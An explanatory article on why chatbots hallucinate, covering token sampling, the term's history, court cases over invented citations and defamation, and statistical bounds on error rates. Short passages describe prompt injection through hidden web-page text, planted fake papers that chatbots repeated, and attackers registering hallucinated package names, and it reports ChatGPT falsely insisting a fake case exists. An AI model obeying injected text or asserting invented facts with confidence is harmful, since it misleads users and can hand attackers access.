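# AI hallucination in chatbots: why models state falsehoods with confidence, and how scammers have used them

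## What counts as a hallucination, and how a chatbot writes an answer

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model produces as if it were fact. The word applies mostly to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports what three chatbots answered in May 2025 when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Kalai is the paper's first author and a researcher at OpenAI. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of the same name, gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games",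 MIT, 2007. Kalai's actual dissertation was "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", which he wrote at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001.

ChatGPT named the right university but got the year wrong by one. All three titles would suit a computer scientist who works on the theory of learning, and a reader without the dissertation would have no good reason to doubt any of them. None of the systems searched the web, and none abstained, which means giving a reply such as "I don't know" instead of an answer.

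### How a chatbot writes an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The pieces need not follow spelling or meaning. For example, a model may take in DEEPSEEK as D, EEP, SEE and K. It does not receive the individual letters, which helps explain another result from the same paper. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 every time.

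When a user sends a question, the chatbot's software turns it into a row of tokens and feeds the row to the model. The model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the row and feeds the longer row back in. The loop runs until the pick is a marker that ends the answer. The probability of a complete answer is therefore a product, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give in a compact form of this:

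p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Each w is a token, and the upright bar means "given".

The software usually picks the next token by sampling, which is a weighted random draw. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the text so far ends in "Kalai finished his dissertation in" and the model gives 2002 a probability of 50 percent, 2001 (the correct year) 30 percent and 2005 20 percent. Half of all users would then see 2002, and fewer than a third would see the correct year. A setting called temperature changes these odds before the draw. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.2 the three years get about 92, 7 and 1 percent, and as T approaches zero the most probable token is picked every time. A low temperature would therefore make this chatbot repeat the same wrong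 year more consistently.

Each token the model picks also affects the ones that follow. Once it has written "Harvard University", the next tokens have to fit a Harvard degree. The model can write a correction later, but the loop never deletes anything. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) note in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that models tend to "snowball" in this way, elaborating on a false start to keep the text coherent.

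The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer has the model predict the next token across a large body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. This produces a base model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, notes that nobody labels the sentences in that text as true or false. The model gets examples of fluent language and has to approximate the overall pattern. A sentence with the wrong birthday is as fluent as one with the right birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would lead to some false statements even if every sentence in the text were true.

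A base model makes a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training, which covers all the later stages of training, turns the model into a usable assistant. Developers show it examples of good replies, have people or other models rate its answers, and reward it for answers that rate well. This process gives a chatbot its helpful manner. It also gives it a tendency to agree with the user, according to *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, a guide for researchers.

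No step in the loop looks up a record. A library catalogue either lists Kalai's dissertation or returns nothing, whereas a language model always produces a next token. Even "I don't know" is a string of tokens, and how likely the model is to write it depends on its probability relative to all the plausible titles. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that would never hallucinate. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does calculations with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so few people would want to chat with it.

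When a chatbot uses a search tool, the software fetches web pages and adds their text to the user's question. The model then continues this longer text in the same way as before. If the pages include a university's record of the dissertation, the correct title becomes by far the most likely continuation. Search reduces hallucinations, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, but it helps little when the pages lack the answer or when the task is to count letters. The model can also misstate a page's contents.

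### How the word reached chatbots

The technical use of the word began in computer vision, where it had a fairly positive sense. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces it to Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade, who used it for software that adds plausible detail to a low-resolution picture. By 2018 the word was also used for a fault. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) examined programs that describe photographs and mention things that are not in them. It proposed two measures: the share of all mentioned objects that are absent from the picture, and the share of sentences that mention at least one absent object. If ten one-sentence captions each name five objects, one of which is absent, the first measure gives 20 percent and the second 100 percent. Any hallucination rate, meaning the share of outputs that contain a hallucination,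 is similarly hard to interpret without knowing which outputs it counts.

In machine translation, "hallucination" came to mean a fluent sentence that barely relates to the original, as described in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (Yan, Meng and Zhou, 2022). *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applied a stricter test to summaries. Trained readers checked five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four written by different systems and one by a journalist, and marked every part that the article did not support. More than 70 percent of the summaries contained at least one unsupported part.

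Maynez and colleagues divided these errors by where the material came from. One article in their study reported that the Conservative politician Zac Goldsmith would stand for mayor of London, with Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One system wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic hallucination because it combines words from the article incorrectly. Another called the candidate Nigel, which is an extrinsic hallucination because that name appears nowhere in the article. An extrinsic hallucination can also be true. One system correctly gave the year of the election as 2016, which the article did not mention. However, over 90 percent of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

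Ji and colleagues applied the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations to other tasks. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. In their translation example, a Chinese sentence means "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday". Translating it as "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore" is an intrinsic hallucination, while "Michael happily went to the bookstore with his friend" is an extrinsic one.

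People usually ask chatbots questions without supplying a document the answer must be faithful to, so the terms have changed. Kalai and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt, as with the Ds in DEEPSEEK, and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or the outside world, as with the dissertation. The correct "2016" was a hallucination under the 2020 definition, but it would not be one now, because the usual definition for chatbots requires a falsehood.

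Researchers do not all accept the usual definition of hallucination. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work.

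Some researchers would drop the word "hallucination" because it means perceiving something that is not there, and a language model does not perceive anything. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) reports that Smith and colleagues argue for "confabulation" instead, the clinical term for false memories that a patient produces without intending to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that this term is more considerate of people with mental illness, but concedes that both words come from psychiatry and liken software to a person.

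The objection to "hallucination" is fair, but researchers who have adopted the replacement, "confabulation", use it for different things. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve it for arbitrary wrong answers, meaning ones that change with the random draw. By their definition, a model that sometimes names the right target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one is confabulating. Kim and colleagues reserve the same word for errors that no rewording or change of settings will correct, which excludes the sotorasib case. Yarin Gal, a computer scientist at Oxford, co-wrote both papers. "Hallucination" has remained the common term.

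### Confident wording and internal probability

Whether an answer states something "as if it were fact" depends on how it reads. Kim and colleagues count a response as confident whenever it does not openly express uncertainty, because such a response gives the reader no cue to check it. By that standard, a wrong answer such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 2002" is a mistake but not a hallucination. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked newer versions of three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and all three answered incorrectly. DeepSeek's answer began with "Of course!", Claude's gave an investment fund as what the letters "most commonly" stand for, and ChatGPT's gave a phrase from machine learning as "one of the most common meanings".

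The wording of an answer can hide how much probability the model gave it. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in the autumn. Each reply on its own looks like knowledge. But if the model had put 90 percent of its probability on a single date, it would give three different dates in three tries less than 3 percent of the time. It was almost certainly spreading its probability over many dates.

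A false answer can have a high probability as well as a confident tone. Farquhar and colleagues point to models that are consistently wrong because their training text repeated a common misconception. Asking such a model again will not expose the error.

Measuring this probability takes care because the same answer can be worded in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" split the probability between them although they mean the same thing, so Farquhar and colleagues group sampled answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. A model is well calibrated if, over many questions, the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often they are right. Similarly, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast. Base models are often well calibrated, but post-training can undo this calibration.

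### Lies, repeated falsehoods and planted text

A liar believes one thing and states another in order to deceive. Deception isn't needed to explain the three dissertation titles, because the loop of prediction and sampling produces such text by itself. Farquhar and colleagues treat the case in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward as a different mechanism. Showing that a model could have given the right answer is not enough to show that it lied. Kim and colleagues found many questions that a model got wrong in one wording and right in another with the same meaning. They compare these errors to a well-known trick question that asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People readily answer "two", although they know that it was Noah.

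A repeated falsehood is a false statement that a chatbot copies from a page or document. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eye disease called bixonimania and posted two fake papers about it, which included thanks to a professor at the fictional Starfleet Academy. Smithsonian Magazine reports that in 2025 ChatGPT might have mentioned bixonimania to a user who described sore, itchy eyes, and Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* reports the same of several popular chatbots.

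The difference affects how the error can be corrected. When a chatbot repeats a falsehood from a page, someone can find that page and retract it. Several chatbots began to give corrected answers on bixonimania after the journal *Nature* reported the experiment. The title "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" has no page behind it to take down. If a chatbot misreports an accurate page, however, the error is the model's own and counts as a hallucination.

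Attackers can also hide text in a web page that instructs any model fetching it to recommend a certain product or hand over a user's data. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A model that complies has failed seriously, but it has not made anything up. Bixonimania is a borderline case. The team planted it for chatbots to find, but it consisted of false facts rather than instructions.

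An attacker can also exploit something the model has made up. The clearest cases involve packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that programmers install by name. Public stores called registries host these packages, such as PyPI for the programming language Python and npm for JavaScript. If a chatbot recommends a package that does not exist, an attacker may be able to register the name and publish their own code under it. With an ordinary chatbot, a person still has to type the name and run the installation. An agent is a model that uses tools to act, such as by fetching pages or installing software. It can install the package before anyone has read the name.

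## Harm to people who believed the answer, from 2023 to now

A false answer can cost people money even when no attacker is involved. Among the well-documented cases, an airline passenger in Canada had the smallest loss.

### A refund rule that Air Canada did not have

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets both ways and sent in the claim on 17 November. Air Canada refused the claim because its policy excluded claims made after the trip. An employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading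 words", but pointed out that its answer included a link to the correct policy.

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, which interest and fees raised to C$812.02. To prove negligent misrepresentation, a claimant has to show that the other side owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. The airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt would not have paid full fare to fly at such short notice.

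Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Rivers reasoned that a chatbot is part of a company's website and that the company is responsible for the whole site. The airline did not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

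The chatbot's false answer may not have been a hallucination. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Moffatt asked the question nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may have written the false rule into a script. Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on where the rule came from, so it would also apply to a rule that a language model invented.

### Court decisions that ChatGPT made up

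Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty that governs claims against airlines. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's research subscription gave him little access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was "a super search engine".

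The *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* by Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) reconstructs what happened from Schwartz's chat history. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue his point, and it produced a general discussion without any cases. It supplied cases when he then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and "more cases", but six of the decisions that ended up in his brief do not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the citations.

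Avianca's lawyers replied two weeks later that they could not find most of the cases. Judge Castel could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. The lawyers then filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. One of these, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", had a docket number and a page reference in the official reports that belonged to other cases. It listed a panel of three real appeals judges, one of whom sat on a different court. The text began with a claim over the death of George Varghese and continued with the complaint of Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". When Schwartz finally asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, it replied that Varghese "does indeed exist" and that he could find it in two legal databases.

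Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 for acting in bad faith and ordered them to write to each judge whose name was on a fake opinion. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had come clean soon after Avianca's reply.

### How many such cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist who teaches in Paris, has kept a public database of similar cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*, since 2025. It lists court decisions, not filings. According to his notes, a decision qualifies if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An accusation from the opposing party is not enough, although Charlotin includes some unconfirmed cases at his discretion. The database therefore leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored.

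Charlotin's list of hallucinations in legal filings held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to Amanda Robert's profile of him, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) had reported 712. Most entries come from the United States, where court records are easier to get. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), which includes suspected cases.

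The quarterly figures for 2026 are falling, which Charlotin attributes mostly to better models. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. The decline may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin seems to add many decisions months after courts issue them, so the latest quarters will probably grow. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases in the database from before 2026, over 200 more than it held when that year began.

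Charlotin himself does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered". Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park partly support him in *A Typology of Typos* (2026). They examined millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid case citations. One reason they offer is that people make many citation errors too. A few thousand invented cases would be hard to see among so many ordinary mistakes, so the result puts some limit on the size of the problem but does not show that it is small.

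### What courts do about it in 2026

Vaquill AI found a median penalty of $3,000 among the American entries that involve a lawyer and a sum of money, counting both fines and payments towards the other side's costs. The largest was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The lawyers had deleted the fake cases from their brief but kept the statements of law that relied on them, which the court called a coverup.

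As in *Mata*, the penalty depends largely on what the lawyer does after someone spots the error. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In June the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also wrote that disclosure and an apology might have reduced the penalties. Some judges impose harsher penalties. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who ended a case over false citations, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

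In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer used an AI tool to revise a brief, and the tool attributed made-up quotations to real decisions. After the other side complained, he filed a corrected version. Markus Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), points out that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the courts had decided. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500 personally. Errors like these are harder to catch than an invented case, because a reader who looks up the citation will find a real decision.

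The most serious example so far is from New Mexico, where Oscar Renee Sandoval is appealing a murder conviction that carries a life sentence. His lawyer, Stephen Aarons, gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other material, expecting what he called "a bulletproof summary". Although ChatGPT had the transcript, its summary included police testimony that no officer had given and witnesses who did not exist, and Aarons put them in his brief. One invented passage described the killer as wearing dark pants and a white shirt. According to *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post from September 2026, the state's supreme court fined Aarons $5,000, held him in contempt and referred him to a disciplinary board. A public defender has taken over the appeal, which is still pending.

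### Invented sources in reports and research papers

The consulting firm Deloitte lost more money over its references than most of these lawyers did. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the firm about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations, and published the report in July 2025. That October, the Associated Press reported that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, had found up to 20 errors in it. He first noticed a book credited to a law professor at his university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. The report also cited research papers that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

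After Rudge told the press, Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte disclosed in a revised version that it had used an OpenAI language model, but it did not say whether the model had caused the errors. The department maintained that the substance and recommendations still stood. That may be true, but the government had also paid for evidence it could rely on, and some of that evidence was made up. According to Craig Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI* (2026), KPMG, another large consulting firm, had a similar embarrassment that year with a report on AI.

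Academic papers have the same problem on a much larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were hallucinated, a figure meant to be conservative. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Each one can waste the time of anyone who tries to look it up, and later papers may copy it.

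### False accusations

In 2023 a journalist named Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open his link. After further questions it produced a summary saying that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. Riehl established this within about an hour and a half and never published the claim, but Walters still sued OpenAI for defamation.

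A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 for three reasons set out by Tedone (2026), each enough to defeat the claim. First, a statement is defamatory only if a reader would take it as fact, and the court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have. The judge reasoned that Riehl had seen repeated warnings about errors and knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses" (quoted in Eric Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). Second, the court found that Walters had proved neither negligence by OpenAI nor the knowing or reckless falsehood that American law requires public figures to prove. Third, it found that he had not shown any damage.

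The ruling is good news for AI companies, but the only reader in the case was an experienced user who checked the answer. A court could well rule differently if an employer read the same accusation about a job applicant and threw the application away.

A German court has since taken a much stricter line with Google, whose search engine puts AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above the ordinary results. For certain searches that included the word "scam", the overview described a publishing house and its subsidiary as "known for dubious business practices", according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. On 28 May 2026 the regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), held Google directly liable. It treated the overview as Google's own content, so Google could not use the legal protection that search engines have for other people's pages. PPC Land's *Google loses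 host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains that the overviews used their own wording and made claims that appeared in none of the sources. The court also worried that victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. If the overview had copied its accusations from a web page, the publishers could at least have pursued the page's author.

Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each repetition. But the ruling is an interim injunction, and Google told reporters it would appeal, according to Security Management.

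In July 2026, a US court refused to dismiss a defamation suit against Google by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. His complaint lists 22 false statements that Google's AI tools made about him between August and October 2025, including that he had a criminal record, had committed sexual assault and had shot a man in the leg. The tools attributed some of the accusations to an ex-wife who does not exist. Google does not claim that any of the statements are true. Starbuck had complained publicly about false answers as early as December 2023, which may help him show that the company knew of the problem.

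In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court decided only that the case could go ahead. At this stage a court has to accept the plaintiff's account as true, and Google had conceded for the sake of argument that an AI's output can be defamatory. There is little evidence so far that people believed the statements. Starbuck describes two people who approached him, one of whom thought he had taken part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. He also claims that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him, but that number came from Google's AI, and Google objected that by his own account the AI is not a reliable source about him.

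### An experiment with medical questions

A false medical answer can injure someone, and court cases are a poor way to find out how often models give one. In a controlled test published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York wrote 300 descriptions of imaginary patients, each with one fictitious laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. They asked six language models to interpret the cases and counted an answer as a hallucination if the model treated the fictitious detail as real, for instance by explaining what the disease does.

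The models did so in 66 percent of their answers on average. An instruction to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty lowered the average to 44 percent. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53 to 23 percent with this instruction. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference.

These percentages measure how readily a model goes along with a false assumption in a question. People often make such assumptions, as when they misremember the name of a drug or misread a test result. Schwartz did something similar when he asked ChatGPT for "more cases" on a point of law for which it had no real ones to give. The percentages don't show how often an ordinary health question gets a false answer, because the researchers built every case to mislead. The models tested are also old by now.

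### Why people believe the answers

Schwartz told the court that the fake decisions had "various indicia of reliability", such as case names, judges from the right places and detailed facts. Judging a document by such details is normally sensible. A person who invents a court decision has to work to make the details fit, so most people who can supply a docket number got it from a real case. A language model produces a docket number as easily as any other text, so details that still impress readers are no longer evidence that the case exists.

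Some of the details were also true. Schwartz confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases in his firm's research service, and the judges named in "Varghese" are real. A reader who finds a few details correct will tend to trust the rest.

Fluent writing also makes false answers harder to notice. LoDuca testified that when he read the brief he was "basically looking for a flow". Fluency is the skill a model learns best from pretraining, so a reader who checks for flow will rarely find anything wrong. Castel, who read "Varghese" for its content, noticed that the plaintiff changed and that the opinion stopped without a conclusion.

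Schwartz could not find "Varghese" when he searched for it, but he thought the decision might be unpublished or hard to get. This is also reasonable with an ordinary source, since databases have gaps and it is very hard to prove by searching that something does not exist. ChatGPT had written the fake in a few seconds, but to settle the matter, the clerk of the appeals court had to confirm that nobody called Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010.

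The people who caught errors quickly already had relevant knowledge. Rudge knew his colleague's field, and Riehl knew how ChatGPT tends to behave. Moffatt had no such knowledge, and people usually consult a chatbot about things they don't know. Checking every answer properly could take them longer than doing the research without a chatbot, which would remove much of the reason for using one.

Courts disagree about who should check a chatbot's answers. Rivers gave that responsibility to the company that runs the chatbot, while the Georgia court expected an experienced user who had seen the warnings to verify the answer. Lawyers have to check everything they file, even when they use better tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article reporting hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in legal research products that look up legal documents before answering.

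## Why learning from text produces false facts: the statistical explanation, 2023 to 2026

The false statements described so far are mostly about specific details, such as a birthday, the title of a dissertation or the docket number of a case. The same chatbots rarely misspell a word or get a country's capital wrong. In 2023, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, proposed a statistical argument about base models that explains much of this difference.

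### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) distinguishes systematic facts from arbitrary ones. A systematic fact follows from a rule, so a model that has learned the rule can state the fact correctly without having seen it before. One example is that 572 is smaller than 120,523. An arbitrary fact does not follow from anything else in the training text. In the paper's example, a reader who missed a post about Alexa Wilkins's lunch last Tuesday could not work out that she had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria.

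Any training text will lack some arbitrary facts. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the approximate chance that one of the missing facts will come up next. Suppose a birdwatcher has noted 1,000 sightings, and 50 of them are of species that she saw only once. The estimated chance that her next sighting is of a new species is 50 in 1,000, or 5 percent. If she erased one sighting at random, its species would disappear from her notebook only if she had seen it once, which is true of 5 percent of the sightings. Her next sighting has about the same chance of being a species missing from the notebook, because both sightings are random draws compared with a notebook of nearly the same size. With a million observations, the estimate is within about 0.6 percentage points of the true chance at least 99 percent of the time, according to a formula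 that Kalai and colleagues use.

Kalai and Vempala apply the estimate to the facts in training data. They call a fact that appears exactly once a "monofact", and the share of training examples that contain such facts is the singleton rate. Suppose 20 percent of the birthday statements in the data give a birthday that appears nowhere else in it. Then about 20 percent of the birthday statements in new text of the same kind will give birthdays the model has not seen. A well-calibrated model assigns about 20 percent of its probability to unseen birthdays, so it states one about 20 percent of the time. The model cannot infer the right date from its training data, and each person has 364 wrong ones, so almost all of these statements are false. The hallucination rate across all the model's birthday statements is therefore at least roughly equal to the singleton rate.

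The proof assumes ideal conditions, in which every training document is true and contains at most one fact, the world does not change, and no unseen statement is much more likely than the others. Kalai and Vempala expect real conditions to make hallucination worse in most respects, but they concede that some complications, such as documents with several facts, might lower the rate. They also show that nobody can prove a much higher floor in general, because a program that repeats facts from its training data, and picks an unseen statement at random at a rate equal to the singleton rate, is almost perfectly calibrated and never hallucinates more often than that rate.

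The result fits country capitals, which appear often in the training data and which models rarely get wrong, but it fits references much less well. Authors publicise their work, so even an obscure paper tends to appear on a personal web page, in a CV and in several indexes. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, yet models invent many of them. Kalai and Vempala suspect that a model lacks the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. Kalai and colleagues note that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same training data. This is a large gap in the explanation, because invented references caused much of the trouble that courts, consultants and journals have had with chatbots.

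### Judging statements and generating them

Kalai and Vempala generalised the result with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang in their September 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. They compare writing a true statement with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Imagine a test made up of many statements. Half are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors drawn evenly from all the plausible false statements. Any language model can take this test. The rule is to mark a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any base model trained on error-free text,

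err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The terms are as follows:

- err is the share of the model's own outputs that are errors.
- err_iiv is the share of the test that the model gets wrong when it serves as the judge ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. For birthdays it is below 1 percent, and for titles, court cases or software packages it is smaller still.
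- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between two shares: how much of the model's output lies above the threshold of 1/|E|, and how much of the training distribution does.

The factor of two arises because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test. The judge may wrongly accept an error, but only if the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's 1/(2|E|) share of the test. The judge may also wrongly reject a valid statement, but only if the model gives that statement very little probability. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements, taken together, the same total probability as the training distribution does. If the valid ones receive almost none of it, the errors among them must receive the rest. The valid statements' weight in the training distribution is again twice their weight in the test.

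The bound can come close to a model's actual error rate. Suppose a model has to state one person's birthday and has no information about it, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so the judge's error rate is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7 percent.

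If the training text always gives a date but the model always replies "I don't know", the model makes no errors. All of its output lies above the threshold and none of the training distribution does, so δ is 1 and the bound allows an error rate of zero. A model can therefore avoid errors by abstaining, but it then no longer matches its training text.

The proof uses only the probabilities of whole statements, so the same bound would apply to a model that produced each statement all at once. It therefore does not depend on the common explanation that chatbots hallucinate because they write one token at a time and can start a sentence they have no true way to finish. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also speak one word at a time.

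### Why pretraining keeps the calibration term small

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the training text, averaged over that text. The loss is high when the model gives real text a low probability.

Suppose statements above the threshold make up 80 percent of the training text but only 70 percent of the model's output. Raising the probability of all those statements by the same small factor, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to one, would lower the loss. Pretraining makes many small adjustments that lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ, the gap between the two shares, equals the size of the slope of the loss as this factor changes. If training ends at a point where no small adjustment helps, the slope is zero and so is δ. This requires a model flexible enough to make the adjustment, which a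 large network should be.

A small δ is a modest requirement, since even a model that has learned nothing has a δ of zero if it spreads its probability evenly over every plausible statement. The main evidence on δ from a real system is OpenAI's measurement of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge, however, that picking A, B, C or D is different from generating statements freely, which is what the theorem covers.

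### The birthday example in numbers

For arbitrary facts, the 2025 preprint turns the general bound into one that contains the singleton rate. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. The 2 comes from the two valid replies to each question, the true date and "I don't know".

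Take a singleton rate of 20 percent, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration. With 100 million training examples, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18.0 percent. With one million, the last correction grows to 0.118 and the bound falls to 7.7 percent. Below roughly 330,000 examples the result is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The preprint also describes a simple calibrated program and proves, again with at least 99 percent probability, a ceiling on its error rate. The same numbers give this:

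| Training examples | Floor for any calibrated model | Ceiling for the simple program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10 million | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% | 20.0% |

Elsewhere, Kalai and colleagues state the result more simply, saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. According to the table, this is a good approximation only for large samples. Even then, the lower bound levels off at about 19.5 percent, because the term 2/|E| does not shrink as the data grow.

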